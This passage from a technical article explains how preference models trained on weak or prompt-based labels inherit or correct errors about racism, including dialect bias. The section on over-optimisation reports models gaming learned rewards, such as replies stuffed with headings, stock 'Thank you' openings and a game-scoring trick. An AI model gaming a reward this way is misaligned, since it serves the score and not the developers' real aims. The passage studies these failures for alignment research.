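The erratic teacher's errors are unrelated to both features, so its student learns none of them. The biased teacher's student learns the rule exactly, and it scores harmless replies in the dialect at −1 and racist replies in standard language at 0. The biased teacher therefore has the worse student, even though it ranks more pairs correctly than the erratic one. No experiment has measured these figures, and real teachers probably make both kinds of mistake.

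The most accurate generator is therefore not necessarily the best choice for developers who have several available. In simulations by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when they had more structure. They left the question of how often accuracy and value differ this much in practice to future work.

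Many training methods keep the weights small, which shrinks the student's scores towards zero. The simple formula then needs another term, because an error in the teacher's labels can cancel the error from shrinkage. Suppose the correct score is 1 and training always halves the score in the labels. A correct label would give the student a score of 0.5, while a label of 2 would give it the correct score of 1.

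### When similar texts correct a mistake

A large neural network can often fit any labels it trains on, so the limits of its features may not make it drop any label errors. It may still drop an error if copying it would mean contradicting correct labels on similar texts. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) bases a proof on this idea. The paper is by a different group from the one behind selective training.

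They define the neighbours of a text, for example, as its fluent paraphrases. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy one wrong label without also getting the correctly labelled paraphrases wrong. So the student learns the correct labels, as in the earlier example of twenty pairs with the same joke.

The proof considers texts with the same correct label, such as all non-racist replies, and makes four assumptions about them:

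- The teacher labels fewer than half of these texts wrongly.
- The student gives most texts the same label as their neighbours.
- The correctly labelled texts have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. This is the expansion condition, and a number c measures its strength. If the student is right and consistent on 80% of the correctly labelled texts and c is 0.5, the neighbours of those texts must include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones.
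- The student agrees with the teacher's labels reasonably often.

Let α be the share of texts that the teacher labels wrongly, d the share on which student and teacher disagree, and ρ the share on which the student is inconsistent with neighbouring texts. The student's true error is then at most

d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ / (1 − 2α)

Without the expansion condition, the best general limit would be d + α, because the student could be wrong both where it disagrees with the teacher and where the teacher is wrong. A larger c lowers the limit, possibly below the teacher's error.

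Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier using features from SentenceBERT, a network that represents the meaning of sentences. The researchers used a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to write neighbouring reviews, and estimated c from them. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs, measured on reviews the teacher had labelled.

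| Reviews | Estimated c | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. Similarly, the formula limits a fully consistent student's error to 9% on negative reviews, which is lower than the teacher's error, and to 37% on positive reviews, which is higher. Overall accuracy would have hidden this difference. The estimates of c are approximate because the researchers could not search every possible set of texts for the weakest expansion.

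The student's features were essential to improving on the teacher's labels. A student that only counted words could reproduce those labels exactly, errors included, by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring every other word.

For racism, the most important assumption is probably that the preference model scores similar replies alike. Suppose the teacher labels most harmless replies in a dialect as racist, but correctly labels the same remarks in standard language. If the preference model scored both versions alike, the correct labels could outweigh the wrong ones. But a model that recognises the dialect can score the two versions differently and fit both sets of labels, including the wrong ones. Paraphrases that keep the dialect would not help, since the teacher would mislabel most of them too. Only the evidence on racism can show whether preference models actually treat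 dialects this way.

### Too few labels and too much training

The amount of training data also affects which mistakes a student keeps. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied this with small image-style networks and artificial data. Each example contained two patches with clues to its label and one patch of random noise. Both clues were easy in 40% of examples, both were hard in 30%, and one was easy and the other hard in the remaining 30%.

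The weak teacher was a linear network that could use only the easy clues. It had to guess when both clues were hard, so about 85% of its labels were right overall. The strong student could learn both kinds of clue. The teacher labelled the mixed examples correctly because of their easy clue, and the student could then learn that the hard clue beside it indicated the same label.

Something similar might happen with racism. If a generator's racist replies often combine a crude insult with a subtle stereotype, even a teacher that recognised only insults would label them correctly. A preference model trained on those labels could learn to give low scores to replies containing the stereotype, even polite ones with no insult.

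Oh and colleagues trained students on 75, 2,000 and 20,000 examples with the teacher's labels. With 75 examples, the student reproduced all the labels, including the wrong ones, but was only about as accurate as its teacher on new examples because it had memorised the noise in individual examples. With 2,000 examples, it still learned the teacher's wrong labels but surpassed the teacher, because the hard clues recurred often enough to outweigh what it had memorised.

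In their theory, the number of examples the student needs is inversely proportional to the square of the share that are mixed, so halving that share would quadruple the total needed. This suggests that replies combining obvious and subtle racism may be disproportionately useful for training a preference model.

With 20,000 examples, the student was nearly perfect on new examples early in training, when it still disagreed with many of the teacher's wrong labels. As training continued, it fitted more of those labels and became less accurate on new examples. Its accuracy often fell to about the teacher's level, and sometimes below it.

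Oh and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that this decline occurs because the wrong labels come to dominate training. The preference model's penalty also allows this. Once the model correctly scores one reply in a pair three points above the other, a wrong label changes the scores about twenty times as much as a correct one. If 10% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, their combined effect is more than twice that of the correct labels. If the model can't distinguish the mislabelled pairs from the others, the lead shrinks only to 2.2 points, where the two effects balance, and the ranking stays correct. If it can distinguish them, it can reverse the ranking of those pairs alone.

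The pattern was weaker in a test with handwritten digits. Oh and colleagues darkened some digits to make them hard to see, surrounded the images with noise, and trained the networks to tell even numbers from odd.

| Examples labelled by the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
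| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The student's advantage first grew and then shrank, as in the artificial data. However, the student's accuracy typically varied by one to four percentage points across the five runs at each size, so the later decline could be partly chance. Burns and colleagues provide better evidence that long training can do harm, as their student models got worse during training on ChatGPT preferences.

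### Why unlabelled text cannot confirm a gain

Comparing the preference model's choices with the prompt labels on many new pairs would show how often the two disagree. Without reference labels, it would not show which is right, so a developer could not use this comparison to detect an improvement.

In the earlier example with 620 decided pairs, the preference model contradicted the prompt label on 60 pairs and was right on 40 of them, which made it more accurate than the labels. If it had been right on only 20, it would have been less accurate than the labels, with the same number of disagreements.

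Li and Cai proved a general version of this for students trained on a teacher's scores. They imagined two worlds that differ only in which scores are correct. Each text has three properties, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The teacher's score is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The student can detect only the first two, so it learns 2x₁ + x₂.

| | First world | Second world |
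|---|---|---|
| correct score | ½x₁ + x₃ | −½x₁ − x₃ |
| teacher's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| gain | −1 | 3 |

In both worlds, the student drops x₃ from the teacher's score. This makes the student worse than the teacher in the first world, where the teacher scored x₃ correctly, and better in the second, where the teacher scored it in the wrong direction. The texts and both sets of scores are identical in the two worlds, so even with unlimited unlabelled text, any method of deciding whether the student has improved must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

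The same problem arises in choosing between teachers. Li and Cai added a second teacher, whose score is −2x₁ + x₂ − x₃. In the first world, the best student is trained on a mixture of labels weighted five-eighths to the first teacher and three-eighths to the second. In the second world, the best weights are reversed, and nothing in the unlabelled text shows which weights to use.

This is consistent with the misfit result, which measures a gain without correct labels but assumes that the student can express the correct scores exactly. The student in the two worlds can't, because it can't detect x₃. To apply the result to racism, a developer would have to know in advance that the preference model's features captured every relevant distinction, which is much of what the developer wants to find out.

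A model doesn't necessarily need correct labels to improve. Wen, Ankner and colleagues' models improved after training on labels the models had produced themselves, though the researchers needed people's judgements to know this.

A developer can settle the question with a few correct labels, and a larger student doesn't necessarily require more. The number needed depends mainly on how large the gain is, how noisy the correct labels are and how many separate comparisons the developer wants to make. Confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels. In one simulation by Li and Cai, about 100 to 110 labels were enough to identify all the gains and losses correctly nine times out of ten when the comparisons were copies of one another, even with 256 comparisons. When the comparisons were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749 as comparisons were added.

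Labelling randomly chosen texts may miss rare kinds of mistake. If one kind of reply makes up 1% of replies, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

### From simple students to language models

None of these proofs covers a language model whose developers adjust all its weights to fit labelled pairs. The exact formula for the gain uses squared error in scores, whereas a preference model only needs to rank replies correctly. Suppose the correct scores for two replies are 1 and 0. A teacher that gives them 6 and 5 has a squared error of 25 on each but ranks them correctly. A student that gives them 0.4 and 0.6 ranks them wrongly, but its squared error is 0.36 on each, so the formula gives a large gain over the teacher.

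Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the link between misfit and gain to a wider family of penalties, including cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classification. This brought the theory closer to preference models, whose penalty is a form of cross-entropy. In their version, the misfit measures how far apart the teacher's and student's probabilities are. But a lower penalty still doesn't guarantee a better ranking. If a model reduces the lead it wrongly gives a racist reply from five points to one, its penalty on that pair falls from about 5.0 to 1.3, but it still ranks the racist reply higher.

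Another difficulty, which Charikar and colleagues acknowledged, is that a classifier can disagree with its teacher in harmful ways, so the kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. With squared error, by contrast, any disagreement moves the student closer to the truth, provided the student can express the correct scores.

Fine-tuning also changes a language model's features, which makes it unclear which errors the model can't express. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain still matched the misfit when they made the last step of a small simulated student nonlinear, but they had no proof for that case. A large language model could probably express almost any rule for scoring replies, so which errors it drops depends on which rules it learns first and when training stops. The expansion argument allows for nonlinear students, but it concerns labels on single texts. Applying it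 to preference data would require a suitable definition of which pairs count as neighbours.

With prompt labels, the log-likelihood ratio replaces the teacher's scores in the theory. A preference model would probably drop the part of that ratio due to small differences in the generator's wording. But it would keep the part due to generator B mentioning race more often under the racist prompt, a pattern which a strong model can learn as easily as a weak one.

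## Does the ranking hold beyond the training examples?

The theory so far covers new replies of the same kind as those in the training pairs. In use, a preference model has to score other kinds of text, because people send different messages and newer chatbots write the replies. Researchers call this difference between the training text and the text being scored a distribution shift.

After training, the preference model may have to rank replies from an unfamiliar source, some racist and some not. It may also have to rank replies that are all less racist than any in its training data, as happens when developers use it to improve a chatbot that already behaves well. A model could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other.

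### Replies from other sources

A reply has a prompt label only if the generator wrote it in response to one of the opposite prompts, so researchers can't compare the preference model with prompt labels on text from elsewhere. They can still compare it with another judge, such as the generator. In a test of this sort, Liu and colleagues' likelihood ratio was little better than guessing. A trained preference model might do better, since it doesn't have to copy every detail of the generator's probabilities.

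*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with weak-to-strong preference models. It used three collections of preference pairs about harmlessness: Anthropic's, PKU-SafeRLHF, and RAIL, which rates replies on several criteria for responsible AI. In each collection, a small teacher learned from correct labels on half the training pairs, then labelled the other half to train a larger student. The Llama teacher had 1 billion parameters and its student had 8 billion, while the Qwen teacher had 1.7 billion and its student had 8 billion. The researchers then tested each teacher and student on all three collections without further training. The table gives the student's lead over its teacher in percentage points.

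| Student | Trained on | Tested on Anthropic's data | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Anthropic's data | 3.09 | 1.97 | 0.00 |
| Llama | PKU-SafeRLHF | 2.65 | 4.91 | 2.26 |
| Llama | RAIL | 2.44 | 2.04 | 1.03 |
| Qwen | Anthropic's data | 1.48 | 2.05 | 0.52 |
| Qwen | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.85 |
| Qwen | RAIL | 1.53 | 1.72 | −0.51 |

The students beat their teachers in 11 of the 12 tests on unfamiliar data and tied in the other. Their average lead was 1.7 points on unfamiliar data, almost the same as the 1.8 points on the data they had trained on. The first row shows the kind of result that worried Le and colleagues, with a clear gain on familiar data and none on RAIL. The leads are small, and accuracy typically varied by about half a point between training runs, so the smallest leads could be chance.

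Accuracy carried over to other collections much less well than the ranking did. The Llama student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF judged 90.8% of that collection's test pairs correctly, but only 79.2% of RAIL's and 64.2% of Anthropic's. It stayed ahead of its teacher because the teacher's accuracy fell too. Models of the same size, each trained on correct labels from the collection it was tested on, reached 91.1% on RAIL and 72.5% on Anthropic's data.

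Most of that gap would have remained even with better labels. With correct labels for PKU-SafeRLHF, the large model reached only 81.2% on RAIL and 64.9% on Anthropic's data. Across all the tests on unfamiliar data, including a similar set on helpfulness, the ordinary student was 6.37 points less accurate than a large model trained for the collection being tested. Correct labels reduced that shortfall to 5.22 points, so the teacher's mistakes accounted for only 1.15.

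The collections differ in their messages, the source of the replies and the rules for judging them, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Length may have mattered, since the preferred reply is the longer one in 43% of Anthropic's pairs but only 34% of RAIL's. Unfamiliar data doesn't always reduce accuracy. A large model trained on correct labels for Anthropic's data scored 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%.

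None of the three collections isolates racism, and the labels came from a trained judge instead of opposite prompts. But the results suggest that a preference model can remain better than the weaker judge that labelled its training data, even on text that differs from that data. They also suggest that developers who want high accuracy on a new chatbot's replies need training pairs that resemble those replies.

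### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset damaged knowledge the large model already had. A language model represents each word of a reply as a long list of numbers, and a preference model calculates its score from the lists in its last layer. Training on one dataset can change these lists so that they capture whatever predicts its labels but lose distinctions that would be useful on other data.

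Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps an unchanged copy of the original model beside the one in training. Both models read the same replies, and the training penalty becomes

preference penalty + λ × D

where D is the average squared difference between the two models' numbers for the words in the replies. The constant λ determines how strongly the method resists change. Le and colleagues chose 0.0001. Values ten and a hundred times larger did no better in any of nine tests, and usually did worse, because the model then had too little freedom to learn the task. Once training ends, developers can discard the copy.

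On unfamiliar harmlessness data, anchoring raised the student's average lead over its teacher from 1.7 points to about 2. Across all the unfamiliar datasets, it reduced the shortfall due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. It could not reduce the 5.22-point shortfall that remains even with correct labels. One Qwen student trained on helpfulness data still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on another dataset.

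Simpler ways of limiting change, such as stopping early or training fewer parameters, gave smaller overall improvements in the setting where the researchers compared them most fully. For racism, anchoring would probably help to preserve a distinction the original model already made between racist and harmless text, but it would preserve that model's prejudices equally well.

### What the model prefers when the labels leave a choice

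*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) gives a clue to what preference models rely on when their training data doesn't settle a question. The study built 69 distribution shifts to test whether preference models learn to judge how well a reply follows instructions. Many results looked excellent. For example, LLaMA 30B, trained to compare answers to programming problems, was 84% accurate on questions about American history.

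Other tests used cases where the reply that followed the instructions lacked qualities such replies usually have. After ordinary training, the model often preferred a disobedient reply if the message offered the writer $100 to disobey. When the instructions asked for an unhelpful answer, a version trained on history questions preferred one only 12% of the time, although training on examples of these requests could raise this to 100%. Clymer and colleagues concluded that these models favoured replies typical of internet text, where people like money and answers are meant to help.

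The researchers compared the trained model with a much simpler rule, which chooses the reply to which the original language model assigns the higher average probability per word. The trained model agreed with this rule on 70% of test pairs and with the correct answers on only 66%. The reason for its agreement with the rule is uncertain. If the model had learned the rule because the rule predicted the training labels, it should have followed the rule most closely where those predictions were most accurate, but the researchers found only a weak relationship of that kind. They thought it more likely that features common in the original training text are easier for the model to detect.

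This could matter for racism because a fluent, commonplace stereotype may be more typical of internet text than a careful answer to the same message. If the training pairs never compare the two, the labels wouldn't stop the model from preferring the stereotype. Using a larger model didn't reliably help in the tests that separated instructions from what usually accompanies them, although it did help when only the subject or format changed.

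Adding examples of the missing kind sometimes worked very well. For some shifts, six among 650 training examples were enough to change the model's behaviour. But when the better reply in training had always been the shorter one, the model still preferred short replies after counterexamples made up 10% of its training data. These experiments are old and used small training sets, but newer models can still use the wrong distinction. In Canavan and colleagues' 2026 tests, models detected toxicity when asked about something else.

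### Replies better than any in the training data

Claim (c) requires the preference model to choose among replies to the non-racist prompt, and those replies may all be fairly good. Prompt labels help little with this, because they never show which of two acceptable replies is better.

Generator A's prompts change only how often it writes something racist, so every non-racist reply has the same likelihood ratio, 2.67, and an ideal preference model gives them all the same score. For generator B, a reply that doesn't mention race has a ratio of 15, while a harmless discussion of race has a ratio of 0.2. The model scores the first reply higher by the natural logarithm of 75, or 4.3 points, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 98.7% preference. Neither reply is racist, so the entire difference comes from something else the prompts changed.

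Racism also has degrees, and a reply to the non-racist prompt might still contain a faint stereotype that a better reply would avoid. Whether the ideal score keeps rising as replies improve depends on how the two sets of replies are distributed. In Yang and colleagues' theory, replies to each prompt follow bell curves of equal width along a scale of harmlessness. If the averages are 3 standard deviations apart, each standard deviation of improvement adds 3 points to the score anywhere on the scale. The model would then correctly rank even replies that are better than all its training examples.

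Equal widths are a convenient assumption, however, and the curve for replies to the racist prompt may well be wider, because the generator sometimes follows the instruction, sometimes refuses and sometimes ignores it. If that curve has a standard deviation of 1, against 0.5 for the other, and the averages are still 3 apart, the ideal score peaks at a reply 1 unit more harmless than the average reply to the non-racist prompt. The score then falls, and a reply 2 units more harmless than that average scores the same as the average reply.

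Only about 2% of the replies to the non-racist prompt, and almost none of the other replies, would lie beyond the turning point. A real preference model would have too few examples there to learn the decline accurately, so its ranking would depend on how it extrapolated from the rest of the data.

Clymer and colleagues tested this kind of continuation by training models on pairs in which one reply was bad and the other worse, then testing them on pairs of better replies. When the replies were answers to everyday instructions, models trained in the ordinary way picked the better one less often than random choice would. The published scores are relative to a baseline, but they imply an accuracy of roughly 20% to 25% if the model was capable of nearly perfect performance. The original model's probabilities favoured the wrong replies even more strongly, so training reduced the problem but did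 not fix it.

This test was one of 15 that the researchers picked because models did poorly on them. Two similar tests were not among the 15, including one that trained models to prefer programs with one bug to programs with at least four. Models therefore sometimes continue a pattern from poor examples to good ones, but a developer can't assume they will, even when every training label is correct.

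### The case for extrapolation

Video games provide the clearest evidence that a model can learn from poor examples what better ones would look like. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) took 12 recordings of a computer player at different stages of learning and ranked them from worst to best. Twelve recordings allow only 66 comparisons, so the researchers cut the recordings into short clips and used about 6,000 pairs for most games, labelling the clip from the better recording as better.

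The researchers trained a neural network to score each moment of play, using a Bradley–Terry penalty on the total scores of the two clips. They hid the game's own score so that the network could not read it. They then trained a new player to maximise the learned score. The player beat the best recording in seven of eight games, and more than doubled that recording's result in four. The table shows the best of three training runs for some of these games.

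| Game | Best recording | New player | Did the learned score track the true score beyond the recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | yes |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | poorly |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | poorly |

In Breakout, the network had learned to give higher scores for removing bricks, and it continued to do so past the point that any recording reached. The Q*bert result is harder to interpret because the learned score was a poor guide to good play, yet the new player found a repeatable trick for earning points that appeared in none of the recordings. As with Yang and colleagues' chatbots, good behaviour after training did not prove that the ranking was accurate.

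Brown and colleagues also tried labels that resemble prompt labels. They ranked recordings of simulated robots by when the robots had produced them, assuming that a learner usually improves, and didn't check which performance was better. In the hardest version of a running task, the robot in the best recording covered a distance of 12.5. A robot trained on the true ranking covered 46.9, and one trained on the time order covered 51.4. On a hopping task, the method also worked when up to about 15% of the comparisons were randomly wrong. It failed with a four-legged robot that covered 54.6 in its best recording. The new robots covered only 7.3 when trained on the true ranking and 1.3 when trained on the time order.

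### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, again with labels based on where a reply came from. They had two small Qwen models answer the same messages, and always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. They used the pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters, by DPO.

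The student model's average score on 11 tests of mathematics, knowledge, programming and other abilities rose from 57.2 to 63.4, well above the 57.5 scored by the model that wrote the preferred answers. Training on pairs made with much larger models and judged by GPT-4o gave a score of 63.0. Even pairs from Qwen models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters raised the student's score to 59.3, although the better of those two models scored 45.8.

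Imitation did not have this effect. In a separate experiment with answers from older, weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 63.9 to 56.1 when the model learned to copy the preferred answers, but rose to 64.5 when it learned to prefer them to worse ones. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models can learn more from comparing better and worse answers than from imitating answers.

GPT-4o's choices matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and replacing the labels with those choices produced a slightly lower average, 62.9. Labels based on origin can therefore be about as useful as a strong judge's, at least when origin predicts quality this well.

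Geng and colleagues explain the result with a simple classifier defined by a direction in a space with many dimensions. The closer its direction is to the correct one, the more accurate it is. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the correct direction is (1, 0), the better teacher's is (0.30, 0.95) and the worse teacher's is (0.10, 0.99). Both teachers' directions are far from the correct one, but subtracting the second from the first leaves (0.20, −0.04), which points nearly the right way. The student learns from this difference, in which most of the teachers' shared error cancels out.

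The cancellation is incomplete if the teachers' mistakes differ. In their proof, the student improves when

(a_better − a_worse)(1 − a_student²) > a_student × s

where each a is the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and the correct one, so that a perfect model has a value of 1. The left side measures the useful signal. On the right, s measures how far the remaining difference between the teachers points the same way as the student's existing mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, directions chosen independently are almost perpendicular, so s is usually small. Training must still stop before the student learns too much of the remaining error.

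Opposite prompts play much the same role as the two teachers, but the theorem is less reassuring here for two reasons. First, if the generator mentions race more often under one prompt than the other, subtraction doesn't remove that difference between the replies. Second, a preference model that began as a copy of the generator may share its associations, in which case s need not be small.

Cancellation can also remove a useful training signal. If the generator repeats a stereotype equally often under both prompts, the likelihood ratio of replies containing it is close to 1, so training does little to make the preference model penalise the stereotype. No amount of extrapolation from the difference between the prompts would then eliminate it.

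Extrapolation in these experiments also needed a suitable difference between the paired answers. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with those from models of 14 or 32 billion, training made the student model worse, perhaps because it learned to avoid the smaller models' answers, which were far better than its own. They also trained the final language model directly, so they didn't measure whether a separate preference model could rank good replies.

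### Choosing too strongly

Geng and colleagues' smallest experiment shows how far a learned preference can extend beyond the training examples. They counted a reply as better if it had more bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B initially averaged 5.9 headings per reply. After they trained it to prefer replies with three headings to replies with two, it averaged 81, turning almost every word into a heading. These replies scored far higher on the experiment's measure, but they would not have satisfied a developer who wanted clearly organised replies.

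A model can usually keep improving at games and benchmark tests, but a reply with no racism cannot be made less racist. If training keeps rewarding changes in the same direction, the model can raise its score only by changing something else that affects the score. With generator B, that would mean avoiding the subject of race altogether.

When developers select replies by a learned score, true quality usually improves at first. As selection gets stronger, quality can eventually fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. This happens because the highest-scoring replies include some that the model overrates, and a wider search is more likely to find them.

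An example shows how this could defeat claim (c). Suppose 20% of the generator's replies to the non-racist prompt are racist, as before. The preference model correctly gives low scores to most of these, but 1% of all replies contain a covert kind of racism that it scores above everything else. In pairs with one racist and one non-racist reply, it would still be right 95% of the time. With n independent draws, the share of racist replies among those it selects is

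1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.19ⁿ

because it picks a racist reply if at least one draw is covertly racist, or if every draw is racist in the ordinary way.

| Replies drawn | Racist share with this model | Racist share with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 9.6% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | almost 0% |

Selecting replies with the preference model reduces racism when there are only a few draws, but from 23 draws onwards its choices contain more racism than the generator's unselected replies. The share of mixed pairs ranked correctly, q, is 95% regardless of the number of draws, so even measuring it correctly would not detect the problem. The problem would start at fewer draws if the covert replies were more common, and would never arise if the model ranked them below harmless ones.

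Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall with language models. They used a large preference model in place of people to label pairs, and trained smaller preference models on its labels. They could then select replies with a small model and see what happened to the large model's score, which counted as true quality. For selection from n replies, a simple curve described the change:

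change in true quality = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The constant α describes how much selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the preference model's errors reduce that benefit. Quality peaks when the distance d reaches α/(2β), so halving β doubles how far developers can go before quality falls. d grows slowly with the number of replies drawn, from 0.8 for four to 1.9 for a hundred. Larger preference models and more training data raised the peak.

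Le and colleagues tested mild selection on helpfulness data by having their Llama students pick the best of four replies. A student trained on the same collection chose the best reply 53.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Students trained on two other collections chose it 45.2% and 44.2% of the time. These two students' rankings were still useful on unfamiliar text, but four candidates are too few to reveal rare replies that a model badly overrates.

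Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, so it can search for high-scoring replies much more extensively than choosing among four replies can. The chatbots that learned to begin with "Thank you" or "Sorry" were an early, harmless example of over-optimisation. For claim (c), a preference model trained on opposite prompts is therefore more likely to reduce racism when developers use it to choose among a few replies than when they train a chatbot at length to maximise the preference model's score.

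## Which errors about racism pass from the labels to the model?

A preference model tends to learn labelling errors that recur on a kind of reply it can recognise. Errors about racism often recur this way because people and language models both consistently misjudge certain kinds of text. The best-documented example is the misjudgement of harmless text in a dialect that listeners associate with Black speakers.

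### Harmless text in African American English

African American English has its own regular grammar. Speakers may say "she late" where standard American English requires "she is late". People who look down on the speakers often hear the dialect as rude, and their judgements can enter models' training data. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets in the dialect were more likely than others to be labelled "offensive".

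*Rejected Dialects* (2025) looked for a similar bias in 17 popular preference models. The researchers used fixed rules to translate the messages and replies in RewardBench test pairs into African American English. Translation should not change which reply is better, so an unbiased model would do equally well on both versions. All 17 models did worse on the translated version, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the new mistakes concerned safety. For example, when a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored a refusal above a reply that supplied a number, but it reversed that ranking after translation.

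Lower accuracy might only mean that the models understood the dialect less well, so the researchers also compared the scores of the same reply in both forms. All 17 models scored the standard version higher. They preferred a standard reply even when the user's message was in African American English. On human-written texts, however, nine models preferred the dialect, six preferred standard English and two had no clear preference. These texts were mostly social media posts with no message to answer, which is not what preference models usually score. The translation rules can produce unnatural sentences, which a model might penalise whatever the dialect, so the results on translated text may overstate the bias.

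*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a later study, found a less consistent pattern. Ten preference models scored the correct answer to a reasoning problem written once in standard English and once in African American English. Eight gave different scores for the two versions, but the differences were small, and which version scored higher depended on the subject. These differences can't affect a ranking by themselves, because a preference model only has to rank replies to the same message. When the models scored single words or parts of words as answers to a question, those found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in standard texts. The models therefore don't seem to penalise dialect words as such.

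Whether a model can tell the dialects apart matters more for learning from labels. In the same study, a simple classifier used the internal features of nine language models to identify the dialect of a problem at least 99% of the time. A separate model, built to compare meanings, gave tweets and their standard English versions an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. A preference model could probably use information about either dialect or meaning, so the similarity in meaning would not stop it from learning wrong labels that apply only to the dialect.

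Nobody judges the dialect when assigning prompt labels, so this bias can enter them only through what the generator writes. The generator probably writes little in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. At those rates, only about 6 to 144 of the 80,000 replies in 40,000 training pairs would be in the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that a standard continuation was more predictable to all six language models, even after a text in the dialect. When the models had to choose between two continuations, most still chose the standard one, though Gemma-3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time.

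The dialect can lower a reply's likelihood ratio if the generator uses it mainly under the racist prompt, perhaps to mock its speakers. If the dialect makes a reply a thousand times less probable under both prompts, the ratio stays the same. Suppose 100 dialect replies in the training data came from the racist prompt and 10 from the non-racist one. A model that judged these replies only by their dialect would learn a ratio of 0.1 for them, which is lower than the 0.29 for generator A's racist replies. It would then rank a harmless answer in the dialect below a racist answer in standard English. None of these studies measured how often generators imitate the dialect in this way.

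### Prejudice that appears only in comparisons

Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched-guise test in 1960 to measure attitudes that people don't express openly. Listeners hear the same content in two accents or languages and describe each speaker. Because the content is the same, any difference in the descriptions reflects the listeners' attitudes towards the speakers' groups. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

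The adapted test takes a tweet in African American English and a standard English version with the same meaning. The researchers insert each into a sentence such as "He says '…'. He is", and read off the probability that the model continues with a particular word, such as "lazy". For a word t, the association score is

q(t) = average of log [ P(t | dialect version) / P(t | standard version) ]

over all the pairs of texts. If "lazy" has a probability of 6% after the dialect version and 4% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive average means that the model associates the word more strongly with the dialect.

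Hofmann and colleagues found that most of the models they tested associated African American English with words more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in people since the 1930s. The same models used more favourable words when a prompt named the race. Larger models showed no less prejudice against the dialect, and training on human feedback widened the gap between responses to the named race and responses to the dialect.

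Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, then tested whether preference training could remove the covert prejudice. They trained Llama 3 8B in three ways, using Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Before training, the model associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much, although associations with openly named racial groups shifted more. Longer training, other preference data, a different starting model and 74,806 training examples translated into African American English also made little difference.

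One of the three methods used a separate preference model to score the chatbot's replies. *Rejected Dialects* had tested the same model, which lost 5 points of accuracy on translated text and preferred standard English in both translated and human-written texts. Using it to score replies was therefore unlikely to make a chatbot fairer to the dialect. Barnhart and colleagues concluded that current methods are inadequate for covert bias, but they acknowledged that their data concerned harmlessness in general and could not be expected to remove that bias completely. Their result does not show what data designed to reduce covert bias might achieve.

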